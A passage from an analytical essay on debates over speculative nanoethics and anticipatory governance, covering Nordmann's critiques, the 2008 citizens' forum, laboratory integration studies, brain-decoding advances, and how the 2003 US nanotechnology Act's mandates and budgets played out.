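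The objection to this rested on Nordmann's claim, in an earlier paper, that ethical concern is a scarce resource and people should not squander it on "incredible futures". Nordmann and Rip restated the claim in terms of opportunity cost, meaning what the same money or attention would have achieved elsewhere. They were replying to ethicists who argued that even remote disruptive scenarios deserve consideration, because raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being caught unprepared. That may be true, but those ethicists were comparing worrying with doing nothing. Nordmann and Rip wanted to compare it with what the same people could have done for patients whose moods and even personalities doctors could alter with electrodes in the brain.

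The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered the charge in 2008. In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) count her among the scholars who think ethical debate should extend to potential future developments. On this view, a scenario's severity matters as well as its likelihood. An ethicist who studies only likely developments may spend years on minor problems and miss an unlikely catastrophe. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, de Jong (2025) similarly allows that a low-probability scenario may warrant serious ethical attention when its potential impact is vast. Roache also objected that a ban on speculation would deny scientists ethical advice about where their research ought to lead, since those outcomes do not exist yet, and would force philosophers to drop some of their most important work.

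Roache's reply refutes any general rule against speculation, but it doesn't answer the charge that speculation took attention from more useful work. If attention should go wherever it does the most good, advocates have to show that nanofactories deserved it. Showing that the danger would be severe is not enough, because they also have to estimate the value of the neglected alternatives. Roache and Nordmann disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that some uses of an ethicist's time are better than others.

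The critics had not measured the share of speculative work either. Nordmann and Rip count the books and papers but don't report how many were speculative, so "most" is an impression, though a common one. Keiper complained of a "sloppy and lazy tendency" to slip from current science to the furthest imaginings of futurists. But his essay also describes much writing on public attitudes, media coverage, fair access and the role of social scientists. None of this writing concerns nanofactories, and some of it may have been an equally poor use of time.

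The scarce-resource argument also depends on people being able to move from one problem to the other. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, said in 2002 that her team had been stunned to find no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials, in a field with over 12,000 citations a year. Filling that serious gap required toxicologists. Treder came from technology and communications companies, and would not have done that work even if he had never heard of Drexler. The criticism is stronger against academics on public grants, because a funder could have paid somebody else, and against anyone who took up officials' time.

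Nordmann and Rip also accused ethicists who discuss a promised technology of lending credibility to the promise. They noticed that the most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical consideration of their predictions. Soft Machines adds that some of the people most prone to speculative ethics have a strong intellectual or emotional stake in the outcome. Motives do not determine whether a forecast is true, but ethical debate can make a forecast seem more credible without any new evidence. A reader who sees a panel of professors debating who should own nanofactories will naturally assume that somebody has checked whether nanofactories can work.

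One small test suggests that this borrowed credibility did not always spread far. Umbrello (2019), in *Explorative Nanophilosophy as Tecnoscienza*, searched three large Italian newspapers. Between 2001 and early 2012 they published 224 items on nanotechnology, and at least six explicitly discussed the futuristic kind. From April 2012 to the end of 2017 they published 55, none of which mentioned molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. The search would have missed articles that described the idea in other words, and Italy may not be typical. Umbrello thinks that speculative visions helped win public support for ordinary nanotechnology. Still, these newspapers' readers very rarely read about nanofactories in them, even in the years when nanoethicists were busiest.

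### Questions that make no sense, and questions worth asking anyway

Nordmann's most philosophical objection is that some speculative questions are unintelligible. He argues that we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are, because we bring our present wants and standards to the imagining. In his view, we therefore have no standpoint from which to judge, for instance, whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. He wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating each other up. He thinks people who debate enhancement avoid the difficulty by treating a human being as a technical system with separate settings, so that "smart" becomes "smarter" and "long" becomes "longer", without asking what the whole life would be like.

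His evidence includes a passage by Treder, from an essay on escaping death, which calls it a cruel trick of nature to imprison the brain in a weak and short-lived body. But the passage concerns Treder's hopes for immortality and has little to do with the Center's policy work. Whatever the argument proves about enhancement, it does not apply to nanofactories, because an official can understand what it would mean for a hostile neighbour to make missiles very cheaply. Questions about life in an age of abundance come closer to what Nordmann had in mind, since people who had never known scarcity might value different things. The Center's questions about arms races, smuggling and surveillance do not require imagining such a change in values.

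Nordmann saw nothing wrong with public debate about molecular manufacturing if society used the vision to reflect on itself. Descartes had similarly imagined a demon that deceived him about everything he saw, and learned from the idea without believing it. Nordmann objected when people presented such reflection as foresight.

Two later defences of speculation rest on similar grounds. The philosopher Armin Grunwald, who first set out his reply in 2010, holds that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology if those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge about the future they are relying on and do not call the result applied ethics. He prefers "explorative philosophy", which examines what people mean by their visions, what those visions assume about human beings, and how well anyone can know such things. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (Michelfelder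 2011) draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can bring out values that people would otherwise overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and allow questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

Both defences succeed, but neither applies to what the Center was doing. A philosopher can learn a lot about property by imagining a machine that makes nearly everything, whether or not the machine is possible. The Center, however, wanted an international administration soon. On Grunwald's terms, its scenarios could help people think but could not by themselves justify a policy. Nor does either defence rebut the objection that this work took time away from other subjects, because a philosopher who raises unvoiced questions about nanofactories could be raising them about something else.

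The argument in the journals ran from about 2007 to 2010 and then faded without an agreed conclusion. According to Umbrello, purely speculative research on nanotechnology had all but died out by 2012. The critics may have persuaded people, but the failure of nanofactories to appear and changes in academic fashion may also have contributed. Among philosophers of technology, the two sides have since moved closer together. Nordmann and Grunwald have written jointly on how to assess visions of the future as products of the present, shaped by their authors' assumptions and interests. De Jong now proposes matching the type of ethics to the maturity of the technology, studying visions and promises first and assessing consequences later, once there is something definite to assess. This approach is sensible if the technology matures slowly enough for people to recognize each stage.

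### Devices that read thoughts

The critics gave examples of futures that they thought received too much attention, and nearly two decades later some of these can be checked. Nordmann and Rip's most prominent example was devices that read people's thoughts. They pointed out that the brain adapts to implants, so other parts of it can take over a function, and that nobody understood the combined system of brain and implant well enough to predict how it would perform. They added that ethicists were assuming rapid progress in linguistics, psychology and the philosophy of mind, where progress tends to be slow.

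Nordmann had earlier criticized a forecast from a 2006 workshop. Paralyzed patients were spelling out words through electrodes at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002. The workshop's draft minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress, such devices might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. The forecast is weaker than Nordmann said, because these figures could have supported almost any date. A twentyfold gain every four years would give about 179,000 letters a minute by 2020, while a steady gain of 38 bits every four years would give about 22. Ordinary conversation, at roughly 150 words a minute, lies between the two. Nordmann also argued that there was no trend to extrapolate, because controlling a device by concentration does not lead to communicating a thought. Some theories hold that a thought exists among people, not inside one person's brain.

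The forecast was some years early, but less foolish than it looked. In 2023 teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco, decoded the attempted speech of volunteers who could no longer speak clearly, at 62 and 78 words a minute. In August 2025 Stanford researchers and colleagues reported in the journal *Cell* that they had decoded sentences volunteers only imagined saying. The system chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and decoded up to 74 per cent of the imagined words correctly. It could also pick up some numbers when volunteers silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to use words. The team took the risk of leaking private speech seriously enough to test a password that the user has to think before decoding begins.

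Engineers trained software to match words to electrical activity in the part of the brain that controls speech, without settling what a thought is. They left the listener to supply the meaning. Nordmann and Rip had expected the slow sciences to hold the technology back, but the engineers largely avoided relying on those sciences. The critics were still right that nobody would soon be reading thoughts routinely. The 2025 work involved four people with electrodes surgically implanted in their brains. In 2023, a team at the University of Texas at Austin published a method that needs no surgery and can recover the gist of a story from a brain scan, but the person must first spend many hours in the scanner and can defeat the decoder by thinking about something else.

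Governments have begun to legislate on neurotechnology. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had recorded from a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut passed similar measures in 2025, with Connecticut's due to take effect in July 2026. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

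In practice, the American state laws matter mostly for consumer devices such as headbands that measure attention or sleep. A 2004 paper of speculative nanoethics by James Moor and John Weckert, which Nordmann quotes as an example of the mind-reading worry, came close to anticipating this. They wrote that reading someone's thoughts might be difficult, but that capturing signs of a mental state such as anger "might be rather easy". Their claim was conditional and, as Nordmann acknowledged, highly qualified. It has held up better than the confident forecasts or his doubts about the whole subject. They were less accurate about the role of nanotechnology, since the electrodes in the Stanford implants are over a millimetre long.

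The early discussion does not seem to have been needed for the laws. Much of the pressure for them came from a campaign led by the Columbia University neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who published proposals with colleagues in 2017, when decoders already worked in laboratories. People who ignored mind-reading in 2007 and took it up ten years later were still in time, which supports the critics' advice to deal with issues as they become concrete. They could wait because brain implants improve gradually and each one requires surgery. If the Center was right about how fast nanofactories would multiply, anyone who waited for a working one would have had only a few weeks to respond.

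## The case that preparation need not rest on prediction

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted governments to act because nanofactories were coming, and its critics replied that nobody had good reason to expect them. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, thought people could prepare without settling that question. In 2002, he and Daniel Sarewitz, a science-policy scholar, proposed that social scientists study a technology while engineers are still developing it. They called this real-time technology assessment, and it grew into anticipatory governance. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) names its three parts as foresight, engagement and integration (the work inside laboratories).

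Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, insisted that to anticipate is not to predict. He traced the word "anticipate" to the Latin for taking something in beforehand, and connected it with "capacity", which he wanted society to build. On this view, preparation is not wasted when the forecast is wrong, just as a town's fire drills are not wasted if the fire starts in a building where nobody practised. This defence of preparing for things that don't happen is attractive but hard to check, because almost any outcome is consistent with it.

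Guston's group tried the idea out at the Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which he directed. The National Science Foundation had planned to fund one centre with about $13 million, but split the money between two. Arizona State received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, and the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $5 million. With half the expected budget, the Arizona group dropped its planned research themes on equity and on environmental health and safety, but kept privacy and human enhancement. It later restored equity. The initial choice of themes gives some support to Nordmann's complaint about scarce attention, since the safety of nanomaterials was the most immediate problem on the list.

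### Foresight

Guston's group wanted people to discuss several plausible futures instead of planning for a single predicted one. Its staff wrote short fictional scenes that drew on the scientific and professional literature. Nanoscale scientists checked the scenes for technical mistakes, and the staff then gave them to students and others to discuss. In one scene, a brain chip feeds in data at night, and its owner wakes up knowing it. The owner also needs nine months of classes to learn to think with the chip and has to wear a cage around the head to sleep. In another, a company sells equipment that reads the DNA in sewage and compares it with a national register to track individuals. The inconveniences make these scenes more useful than most promotional visions, because they give readers more to discuss than whether they would like to have the device.

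The group also ran three scenario workshops. The first was for a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before the patient felt ill. The second was for a team that wanted to turn sunlight into liquid fuel, and the third was about the future of anticipatory governance. According to Guston, the first workshop led the scientists to change the focus of their research, though he does not describe the change.

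The staff soon found that they had no good account of what makes a scene plausible, and held an international workshop on the question in November 2009. Guston suggested that plausibility might complement probability or even replace it. That seems too hopeful, because there are far more plausible stories than anyone can discuss. Somebody has to choose among them, and a scientist who rejects a scene as technically absurd is making a rough forecast. The method therefore still needs some prediction, though much less than the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's timeline did.

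It is also unclear how the scenes and workshops affected anyone's decisions. *Nanotechnology, Business, and Anticipatory Governance* (Davies, 2011) reports on a workshop that the Arizona centre, then about six years old, held for people from business, law and policy. One conclusion was that researchers still needed to find out how much such methods affect decisions and which kinds of decision they suit.

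### Engagement: the citizens' forum of 2008

The group's most ambitious public exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston explain in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (2008) that they adapted it from the Danish consensus conference, in which a small panel of ordinary citizens studies a technical subject, questions experts and agrees on advice for parliament. The American version had six panels with 74 participants in all, at universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California.

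Participants first read a 61-page background document, which included the fictional scenes, and each panel then met for a weekend. Next, all six panels joined nine two-hour sessions online, some of them with experts on subjects such as brain implants and the regulation of medical technology. After a second weekend, each panel wrote a report that all its members could accept, and participants received $500. Half of the panellists were women, and the panels were about as white as the country. But 31 per cent of the panellists had been to graduate school, compared with 9 per cent of Americans, and only 9 per cent were Republicans, compared with 27 per cent of Americans.

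All six panels worried about whether regulation would work and wanted the public to have more information. Five wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people. These views are sensible, but a panel could probably have reached them about almost any new medical technology.

Cobb helped to run the forum and evaluated it in *Creating informed public opinion* (2011). He gave participants the same questionnaire before and after the forum. Organisers had selected 89 people from more than 350 applicants. Of the 89, 85 came to the first meeting and at most 73 answered the questionnaire both times.

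| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly, out of six | 3.97 | 5.27 |
| Benefits of enhancement exceed the risks | 23% | 46% |
| Risks exceed the benefits | 6% | 28% |
| Risks and benefits are equal | 16% | 23% |
| No opinion on risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Oppose implants that send information from one brain to another | 30% | 51% |
| Support implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% |
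| Medical insurers should pay for most enhancements | 40% | 38% |
| Individuals should pay for most enhancements | 14% | 32% |

Participants clearly learned something. Optimists and pessimists both grew as a share of all participants, mostly because people who had started with no opinion formed one. Among those with an opinion, the share who thought the benefits would exceed the risks fell from 51 to 47 per cent, and the share who thought the opposite rose from 13 to 29 per cent.

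In Cobb's figures, which include undecided participants, the share who wanted insurers to pay for most enhancements barely changed, while the share who wanted individuals to pay rose. Hamlett and colleagues report that support for insurers fell from 74 to 55 per cent, but those percentages appear to leave out everyone who was unsure.

Cobb tested whether participants had gone along with the majority. If they had, each panel's average opinion should have moved further towards the side it began on, and opinions within the panel should have become more alike. On risks and benefits, the average moved that way in only one of the six panels, and the shift was not statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, although few participants had started with strong views to abandon. More surprisingly, participants' knowledge did not explain their opinions or how those opinions changed.

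Cobb acknowledged that the study had no comparison group, so the forum may have achieved no more than having people read the background document at home. He did not think a forum was obviously better than cheaper ways of informing people.

Afterward, participants felt more competent to take part in politics but less confident that the government would listen. That confidence fell only slightly, from 6.78 to 6.6 on a scale from 2 to 10. Cobb called the drop statistically significant, but he used a test that looks for change in only one direction, although he had expected a rise. The evidence for a drop is therefore weaker than his claim suggests.

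The forum's organisers recruited participants to make recommendations for policymakers, but according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, the forum had no formal connection to any policymaker's decision. Guston arranged a briefing for the congressional nanotechnology caucus in March 2009, and the Colorado panel wrote an open letter to its representatives. Neither the chapter nor Cobb identifies a decision that changed as a result.

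### Integration: social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, another member of the Arizona group, wanted scientists to consider the social side of their work while doing it. In one of his early studies, described in *nanotechnology and society*, an "embedded humanist" spent twelve weeks with three graduate engineers, looking for points at which social concerns could affect their decisions. Fisher then organised a much larger project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes a plan for 20 laboratory studies by ten doctoral students, each of whom would join two comparable laboratories in different places.

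The students watched the scientists work and regularly interviewed them about a current decision, asking what else they might do and what might follow. They then told the scientists what they had observed and recorded any changes. Scientists often began by denying that they made decisions. One laboratory director told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here", but a participant in the same study ended an exercise by exclaiming that this really was a decision. Another scientist said there were no politics in the laboratory, then found some in his own technical diagram and decided that politics was everywhere.

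Such remarks show that people had learned to describe their work differently, which is easier than changing how they do it. There is also some evidence of practical change. Fisher told the 2011 workshop that the studies had led to renewed interest in safety practices, publications calling for clearer policy, and closer dialogue with patient groups. Celia Merzbacher of the Semiconductor Research Corporation replied that colleagues she had asked said companies already did much of this informally.

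The comparison cannot show how much of the change Fisher's students caused, because both laboratories in each pair had a student. It shows only how the method worked in different places. The students were also evaluating their own work, in laboratories that had agreed to have them. These accounts describe an interest in safety, but do not report whether accidents fell or whether the research did more good.

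People outside the Arizona group were interested but cautious. Viseu (2015), in *Caring for Nanotechnology*, drew on three years as the in-house social scientist at Cornell University's nanoscale facility and found that the results of such arrangements remained understudied. The sociologist Brian Wynne thought the laboratory results were promising, but argued that taking them further would require involving research funders and the affected public, as well as political changes far beyond the laboratory. A graduate student who realizes that she is making a decision may lack the authority or money to choose differently.

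### Nordmann's objection

Nordmann's 2014 paper *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* extended his earlier attack on speculative ethics to anticipatory governance. He thought people who say they only anticipate the future, rather than predict it, still want a weaker kind of knowledge of it. In his view, good preparation does not require such knowledge, and trying to get it may make people worse at noticing what is already happening. His example was fracking, an old idea that he thought surprised technology assessors because they were watching the latest science.

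Nordmann illustrated the difference with physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball to hit a marked spot. They knew the law of inertia, but many let go directly above the spot, so the ball landed past it. Basketball players do better without the theory. Firefighters and pilots likewise train for events that may never happen to them, but similar events have happened before. He wanted governments to prepare this way, by studying history, building adaptable institutions, and watching the results of their decisions.

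A world transformed by a new technology is a different matter, because the people in it will have changed too. Nordmann again argued that we cannot take up their standpoint, and concluded that judging their technology by our standards is paternalistic. He did not object to imagining a different world and asking whether we would like it. But he thought that once people call that world a possible future, they treat it as already on its way. They can then do little except expect it, try to prevent it or prepare for it, and they lose some of their freedom to want something else.

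Guston had distinguished anticipation from prediction four years before this essay, and Nordmann was trying to show that the distinction fails. Guston had also defended speculation in 2013, warning that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to perpetuate present injustices. His *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) addresses several other criticisms, including the charge that scholars who work closely with scientists come to share their hubris. He concludes that giving previously excluded people a say may not fully solve the problem of governing technology but can help.

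Nordmann shows that anticipation and prediction overlap, but not that they are the same. He is right that the Arizona method relies on some knowledge of the future. Scientists vetted the scenes for technical plausibility, which they would have had no reason to do if the future did not matter. But making several rough judgements about what might happen is very different from announcing that nanofactories will almost certainly exist by 2020, because the rough judgements can be wrong without making the exercise pointless.

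His distinction is harder to apply than he suggests. He contrasts rising sea levels, which extend a trend in the world we know, with mind-reading devices, which would need many breakthroughs and were "not in-the-making". Yet the researchers who decoded imagined sentences in 2025 got there by improving electrodes and software step by step, and people had not changed beyond recognition by then, so a rule that excludes such a device from foresight is too strict.

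Nordmann and Guston both valued imagined worlds as material for debate, distrusted confident forecasts, and wanted institutions that could learn. The political scientist Wilsdon, in *From foresight to hindsight*, backed Nordmann's emphasis on history, which Guston had no reason to reject. Nordmann and Guston differed mainly over how to choose what to discuss. Nordmann would take up the visions that researchers and their funders are already promoting and ask whether anyone wants them, regardless of how likely they are. This avoids forecasting, but a society that takes this approach could miss a danger that nobody is promoting.

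### What would count as failure

A claim to have built a capacity should be testable even if the expected technology never arrives, just as a fire brigade can fail a drill when there is no fire. The Arizona centre, CNS-ASU, reported that its main conceptual achievement was "validating anticipatory governance as a richly generative strategic vision". Whether an idea is generative is a weak test of capacity, because it can lead to many papers and workshops without helping anyone to govern.

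Better evaluations were possible. Researchers could have presented officials with an unexpected development in a simulation, then compared those who had taken part in the centre's exercises with similar officials who had not. If the participants had noticed problems no sooner and considered no more options than the others, that would have shown that the exercises had not built the capacity. Fisher's students could have left some laboratories alone and compared them with the rest, and researchers could have returned to both sets years later. None of the evaluations described here did any of this, and none shows that a later decision went better.

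The centre came closest to a real decision in Phoenix, where its members helped the city's planners with a long-term plan that state law required. They developed scenarios and held seven public events, each with 10 to 120 people. Guston says this gave the city much-needed assistance, but neither he nor Davies reports what changed in the plan.

Guston wrote that the centre's job was to research and demonstrate the methods, not to put them fully into operation. He did not claim that society already had the capacity he described. This is a fair defence of a research centre, but it weakens the larger claim that the work would be useful whatever happened, because showing that society could prepare does not yet prepare it.

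Even a working capacity might have been of little use against nanofactories. The citizens' forum took a month, not counting the time to recruit the panels and write the background document. If nanofactories had developed as fast as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected, society would have needed to agree on a specific plan beforehand, which would have required much more confidence about what was coming. Guston's approach is better suited to technologies that develop slowly.

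### After the federal money

Guston warned in 2010 that the programme behind the two centres was due to end. He thought foresight, engagement and integration worked only in combination, and that this required large, long-lasting grants. The Arizona centre won a renewal of about $6.5 million, but funding for both centres stopped in 2015. Later, the summary of a workshop for the National Nanotechnology Initiative identified opportunities to pay more attention to public trust, participation and other social questions, which the centres had spent ten years studying.

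The ideas spread beyond the centre. In 2013 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a framework under which it asks scientists to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The European Union promoted "responsible research and innovation" throughout its 2014 to 2020 research programme, but gave it less prominence in the next one. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies. The Arizona group deserves some of the credit, but European scholars had been working on similar ideas since the 1990s.

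Researchers also continue to use Fisher's laboratory method. Flipse and Osseweijer tried it in industry, and *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* describes a more recent study with scientists working on the pandemic. The investigators recorded new awareness of the relationship between science and society in two participants, changed attitudes towards it in two, and changed behaviour in one. That is too few people to establish a pattern, but the method is evidently useful to people who have no interest in nanotechnology. However, researchers now use it on its own, and Guston had argued that the techniques had to work together.

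## How much of the preparation was aimed at molecular manufacturing?

Whether the preparation was wasteful depends partly on what the money bought. The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative a basis in law. Someone who read only a few of its sections could conclude that the government was preparing for gray goo.

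### What Congress asked for

In section 5(c), Congress ordered a study of whether developing nanotechnology responsibly required standards, guidelines or strategies. It listed six subjects: self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and artificial intelligence. The list was open-ended but did not mention nanoparticles. The first three subjects closely match the Foresight Institute's guidelines for replicators.

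Section 2(b)(10) required the programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Section 9 provided for an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to study the effects of nanotechnology on society and recommend ways to prevent problems.

Most of the Act concerns research and industry. Congress authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008, but reserved none of it for the studies in section 5. The Environmental Protection Agency could receive up to $24.8 million, or 0.7 per cent of the total. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 189, 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2006), the record of a May 2003 hearing, shows the sponsors' priorities. Senator George Allen opened the hearing by discussing job growth and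 competition from Japan, the European Union, Russia, Korea and China.

Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, asked the congressional staff who drafted the bill how the more exotic clauses got in. Science bills are a low priority in Congress and usually pass by unanimous consent, without debate or a formal vote. Any one member can block a bill this way, so the drafters have a strong reason to give each member something. The language on artificial intelligence reflected the concerns of a single representative. A Democratic representative gave her support in exchange for the clause on citizens' panels and consensus conferences, which Republican staff and the Bush administration opposed.

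The House Committee on Science had also held a hearing on the societal implications of nanotechnology, whose witnesses included Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president. Advocates of molecular manufacturing clearly had some influence on the Act. But one member can obtain a clause by threatening to hold up a bill, so such a clause is weak evidence that Congress as a whole was worried.

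### From molecular manufacturing to self-assembly

Congress replaced the clause the advocates most wanted. According to Phoenix, the House version of the bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, including the main technical barriers and the likely time frame. In section 5(b) of the final Act, Congress instead ordered a one-time study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices.

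In self-assembly, molecules jostle into an ordered structure on their own, as water molecules do when they freeze, whereas mechanosynthesis needs a tool to position them. Manufacturers already used self-assembly to make membranes and other materials.

Rawstern (2003) collected the reactions in *Molecular Nanotechnology*, written for the website Nanotechnology Now. Phoenix complained that the new name was "similar enough to fool people". Peterson blamed "entrenched interests". Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, compared the new study to one on whether integrated circuits were feasible, and hoped that officials would interpret the wording broadly. The science writer Philip Ball, who was not campaigning for molecular manufacturing, did not see the point of the study, since self-assembly plainly worked.

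The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had lobbied for the change. Its executive vice president, Nathan Tinker, told the journalist Howard Lovy that alliance leaders had gone to the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the Commerce Committee. The leaders objected to the House bill's feasibility study and said the government should concentrate on areas with fairly clear market potential in the next 15 years or so. The alliance's executive director, Mark Modzelewski, nevertheless ridiculed the advocates' belief that a cabal had removed the study as an "elaborate fantasy." Tinker's account shows that the lobbying was real, but it does not prove that the lobbying caused the change.

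The alliance's argument about returns on investment was a poor reason not to fund a study, though it would have been a good reason not to fund a large research programme on nanofactories. A study costs far less and might have shown that such a programme was pointless. Reynolds suggested a more plausible motive, that companies feared talk of gray goo and nanoweapons would frighten the public before their products reached the market.

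Some sceptics also wanted the feasibility study. Keiper, who later criticised nanoethics for its speculation, argued in 2003 that people who thought Drexler's ideas were fantasies should welcome the chance to disprove them. Nordmann later called for such a study too. Tinker's account suggests that the alliance also disliked the House bill's reference to self-replicating machines, but the reference survived in section 5(c), where Congress ordered a study of whether such machines needed rules but did not ask whether they could be built.

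### What became of the mandates

The two studies went to a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), reprints all six subjects from section 5(c) in its statement of task. In the preface, however, the committee sets aside the "more futuristic aspects of nanotechnology", such as its use in developing artificial intelligence and "similar topics popularized in science fiction". It thought assessing the need for standards in these areas would be "premature and speculative at best", and chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks".

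The preface does not name self-replicating machines, and the chapter on responsible development never mentions them. The chapter also does not discuss encryption or defensive technologies. Jacobstein, who wrote the 2006 version of the Foresight guidelines, had spoken to the committee in February 2005. The chapter cites his talk once, in a note with two others, as evidence that experts had raised ethical concerns.

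The National Research Council committee used the chapter mainly to discuss the safety of engineered nanomaterials. It described two studies in which researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary carbon black. It also noted that publications on the toxicity of incidental fine particles, such as soot, outnumbered those on engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to 1. Its one recommendation was to expand research on health, safety and the environment.

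Nordmann would probably have approved of these priorities, and they were sensible, since people were already handling nanotubes at work. But Congress had asked whether guidelines were needed, and the committee could have taken a page to say that they were not needed yet, explain why, and list the laboratory results that would change its mind. Instead it dismissed all these subjects together in a sentence or two, without distinguishing a self-replicating machine from artificial intelligence. The committee did examine the feasibility of molecular manufacturing in another chapter, although the wording of section 5(b) did not require this.

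Section 9's more practical result was the competition that the National Science Foundation opened in August 2004, which led to the centres at Arizona State and Santa Barbara. Bennett and Sarewitz trace the idea of a single national centre partly to local politics. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee represented South Carolina, and the committee's staff thought the state's university was well placed to win. The university already had a large grant for such work, and one of its philosophers, Davis Baird, had testified at the Senate hearing, but it lost the competition.

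The foundation's call for proposals included enhanced intelligence and artificial intelligence, but also barriers to commercial adoption, workforce needs, and public participation. The Arizona centre's work on brain implants and human enhancement was speculative, but it was not preparation for nanofactories.

### Where the money went

The totals for the whole Initiative come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's 2015 overview, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The figures for 2006 come from the National Research Council. The last row is an estimate, explained below the table.

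| Purpose | Fiscal years | Amount | Share of the Initiative's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Initiative | 2001–2004 | about $2.7 billion | 100% |
| Whole Initiative | 2005 | about $1.1 billion | 100% |
| Whole Initiative | 2006 (planned) | about $1.04 billion | 100% |
| Whole Initiative | 2010 (the peak) | $1.9 billion | 100% |
| Whole Initiative | 2015 | about $1.5 billion | 100% |
| Whole Initiative | 2001–2015 | about $20.9 billion | 100% |
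| Environmental, health and safety research | 2006 (planned) | $38.5 million | 3.7% |
| Research on social implications, National Science Foundation | 2001–2004 | about $10 million in all | under 0.4% |
| Ethics, law and public communication | 2006 (planned) | $42.6 million | about 4% |
| The two university centres | 2005–2010 | $11.2 million in all | about 0.2% |
| Non-profits devoted to molecular manufacturing | a year in the mid-2000s | about $2 million (estimate) | equal to about 0.2% |

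The 2006 figure of about $1.04 billion is calculated here from the safety budget of $38.5 million, which was 3.7 per cent of the total. Federal spending on ethics and society included the money for the two centres. The non-profits were outside the Initiative and depended largely on donations.

These figures are rough. At the National Research Council committee's workshop in March 2005, Clayton Teague, who directed the Initiative's coordination office, gave the figures of $38.5 million for safety and $42.6 million for ethics, law and communication. At the same workshop, Barbara Karn of the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that safety research received 2 to 3 per cent of $1.2 billion, or $24 million to $36 million. The committee complained that agencies did not track or report their spending consistently.

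The ethics figures need even more care. Bennett and Sarewitz estimated that the National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on a broad range of social research over the first four years, or $2.5 million a year. The official figure for 2006 is 17 times that annual average. Spending rose, but much of the difference is probably because the official figure includes public communication and covers several agencies. The two centres together received only about $2.2 million a year.

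The early grants ranged from about $30,000 to $1.7 million. Their subjects included the history of the scanning probe microscope, emerging ethical and risk issues, methods of public dialogue, and databases. None of these subjects was specific to molecular manufacturing, though some of the work may have touched on it.

The published budgets leave out the non-profits, so their share has to be estimated. If the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the Foresight Institute and similar groups together employed 20 people full time, at $100,000 a year each including rent, travel and conferences, they would have spent $2 million a year. That is 0.19 per cent of the federal programme's $1.04 billion. Twenty people is probably an overestimate, since the Center was mostly the work of its two founders.

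The true figure could be several times higher without changing the conclusion. If a tenth of the federal money for ethics, law and communication also went to molecular manufacturing, that would add $4.3 million and bring the total to $6.3 million, or 0.6 per cent of the Initiative's budget. The non-profits would have needed 385 employees to match the federal safety budget on their own.

This makes it hard to argue that preparation for nanofactories deprived safety research of money. In 2005 the campaign group Environmental Defense called on the government to spend at least $100 million a year for at least seven years on research into the environmental and health risks of nanotechnology. The planned budget for 2006 was $61.5 million short of that. Redirecting all the non-profits' money would have closed about 3 per cent of the gap. Redirecting the entire federal budget for ethics, law and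 communication would still have left a gap of almost $19 million. The other 92 per cent of the Initiative's budget went to developing nanotechnology, and about 6 per cent of that money would have closed the gap.

### Where the attention went

Spending is a poor measure of attention because speculative work can take up a large share of the books and conferences while costing almost nothing. A philosopher who writes about nanofactories needs little more than time, whereas a toxicologist who studies nanotubes in the lung needs animals, instruments and carefully characterised samples.

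Public attention grew quickly. Bennett and Sarewitz searched popular publications indexed by Lexis-Nexis and found 183 mentions of nanotechnology in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They attribute the rise partly to the launch of the Initiative and partly to Joy's essay. They also counted at least 37 science-fiction novels about nanotechnology published between 1985 and 2000. Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a 2002 novel about a nanotechnology catastrophe, became a bestseller.

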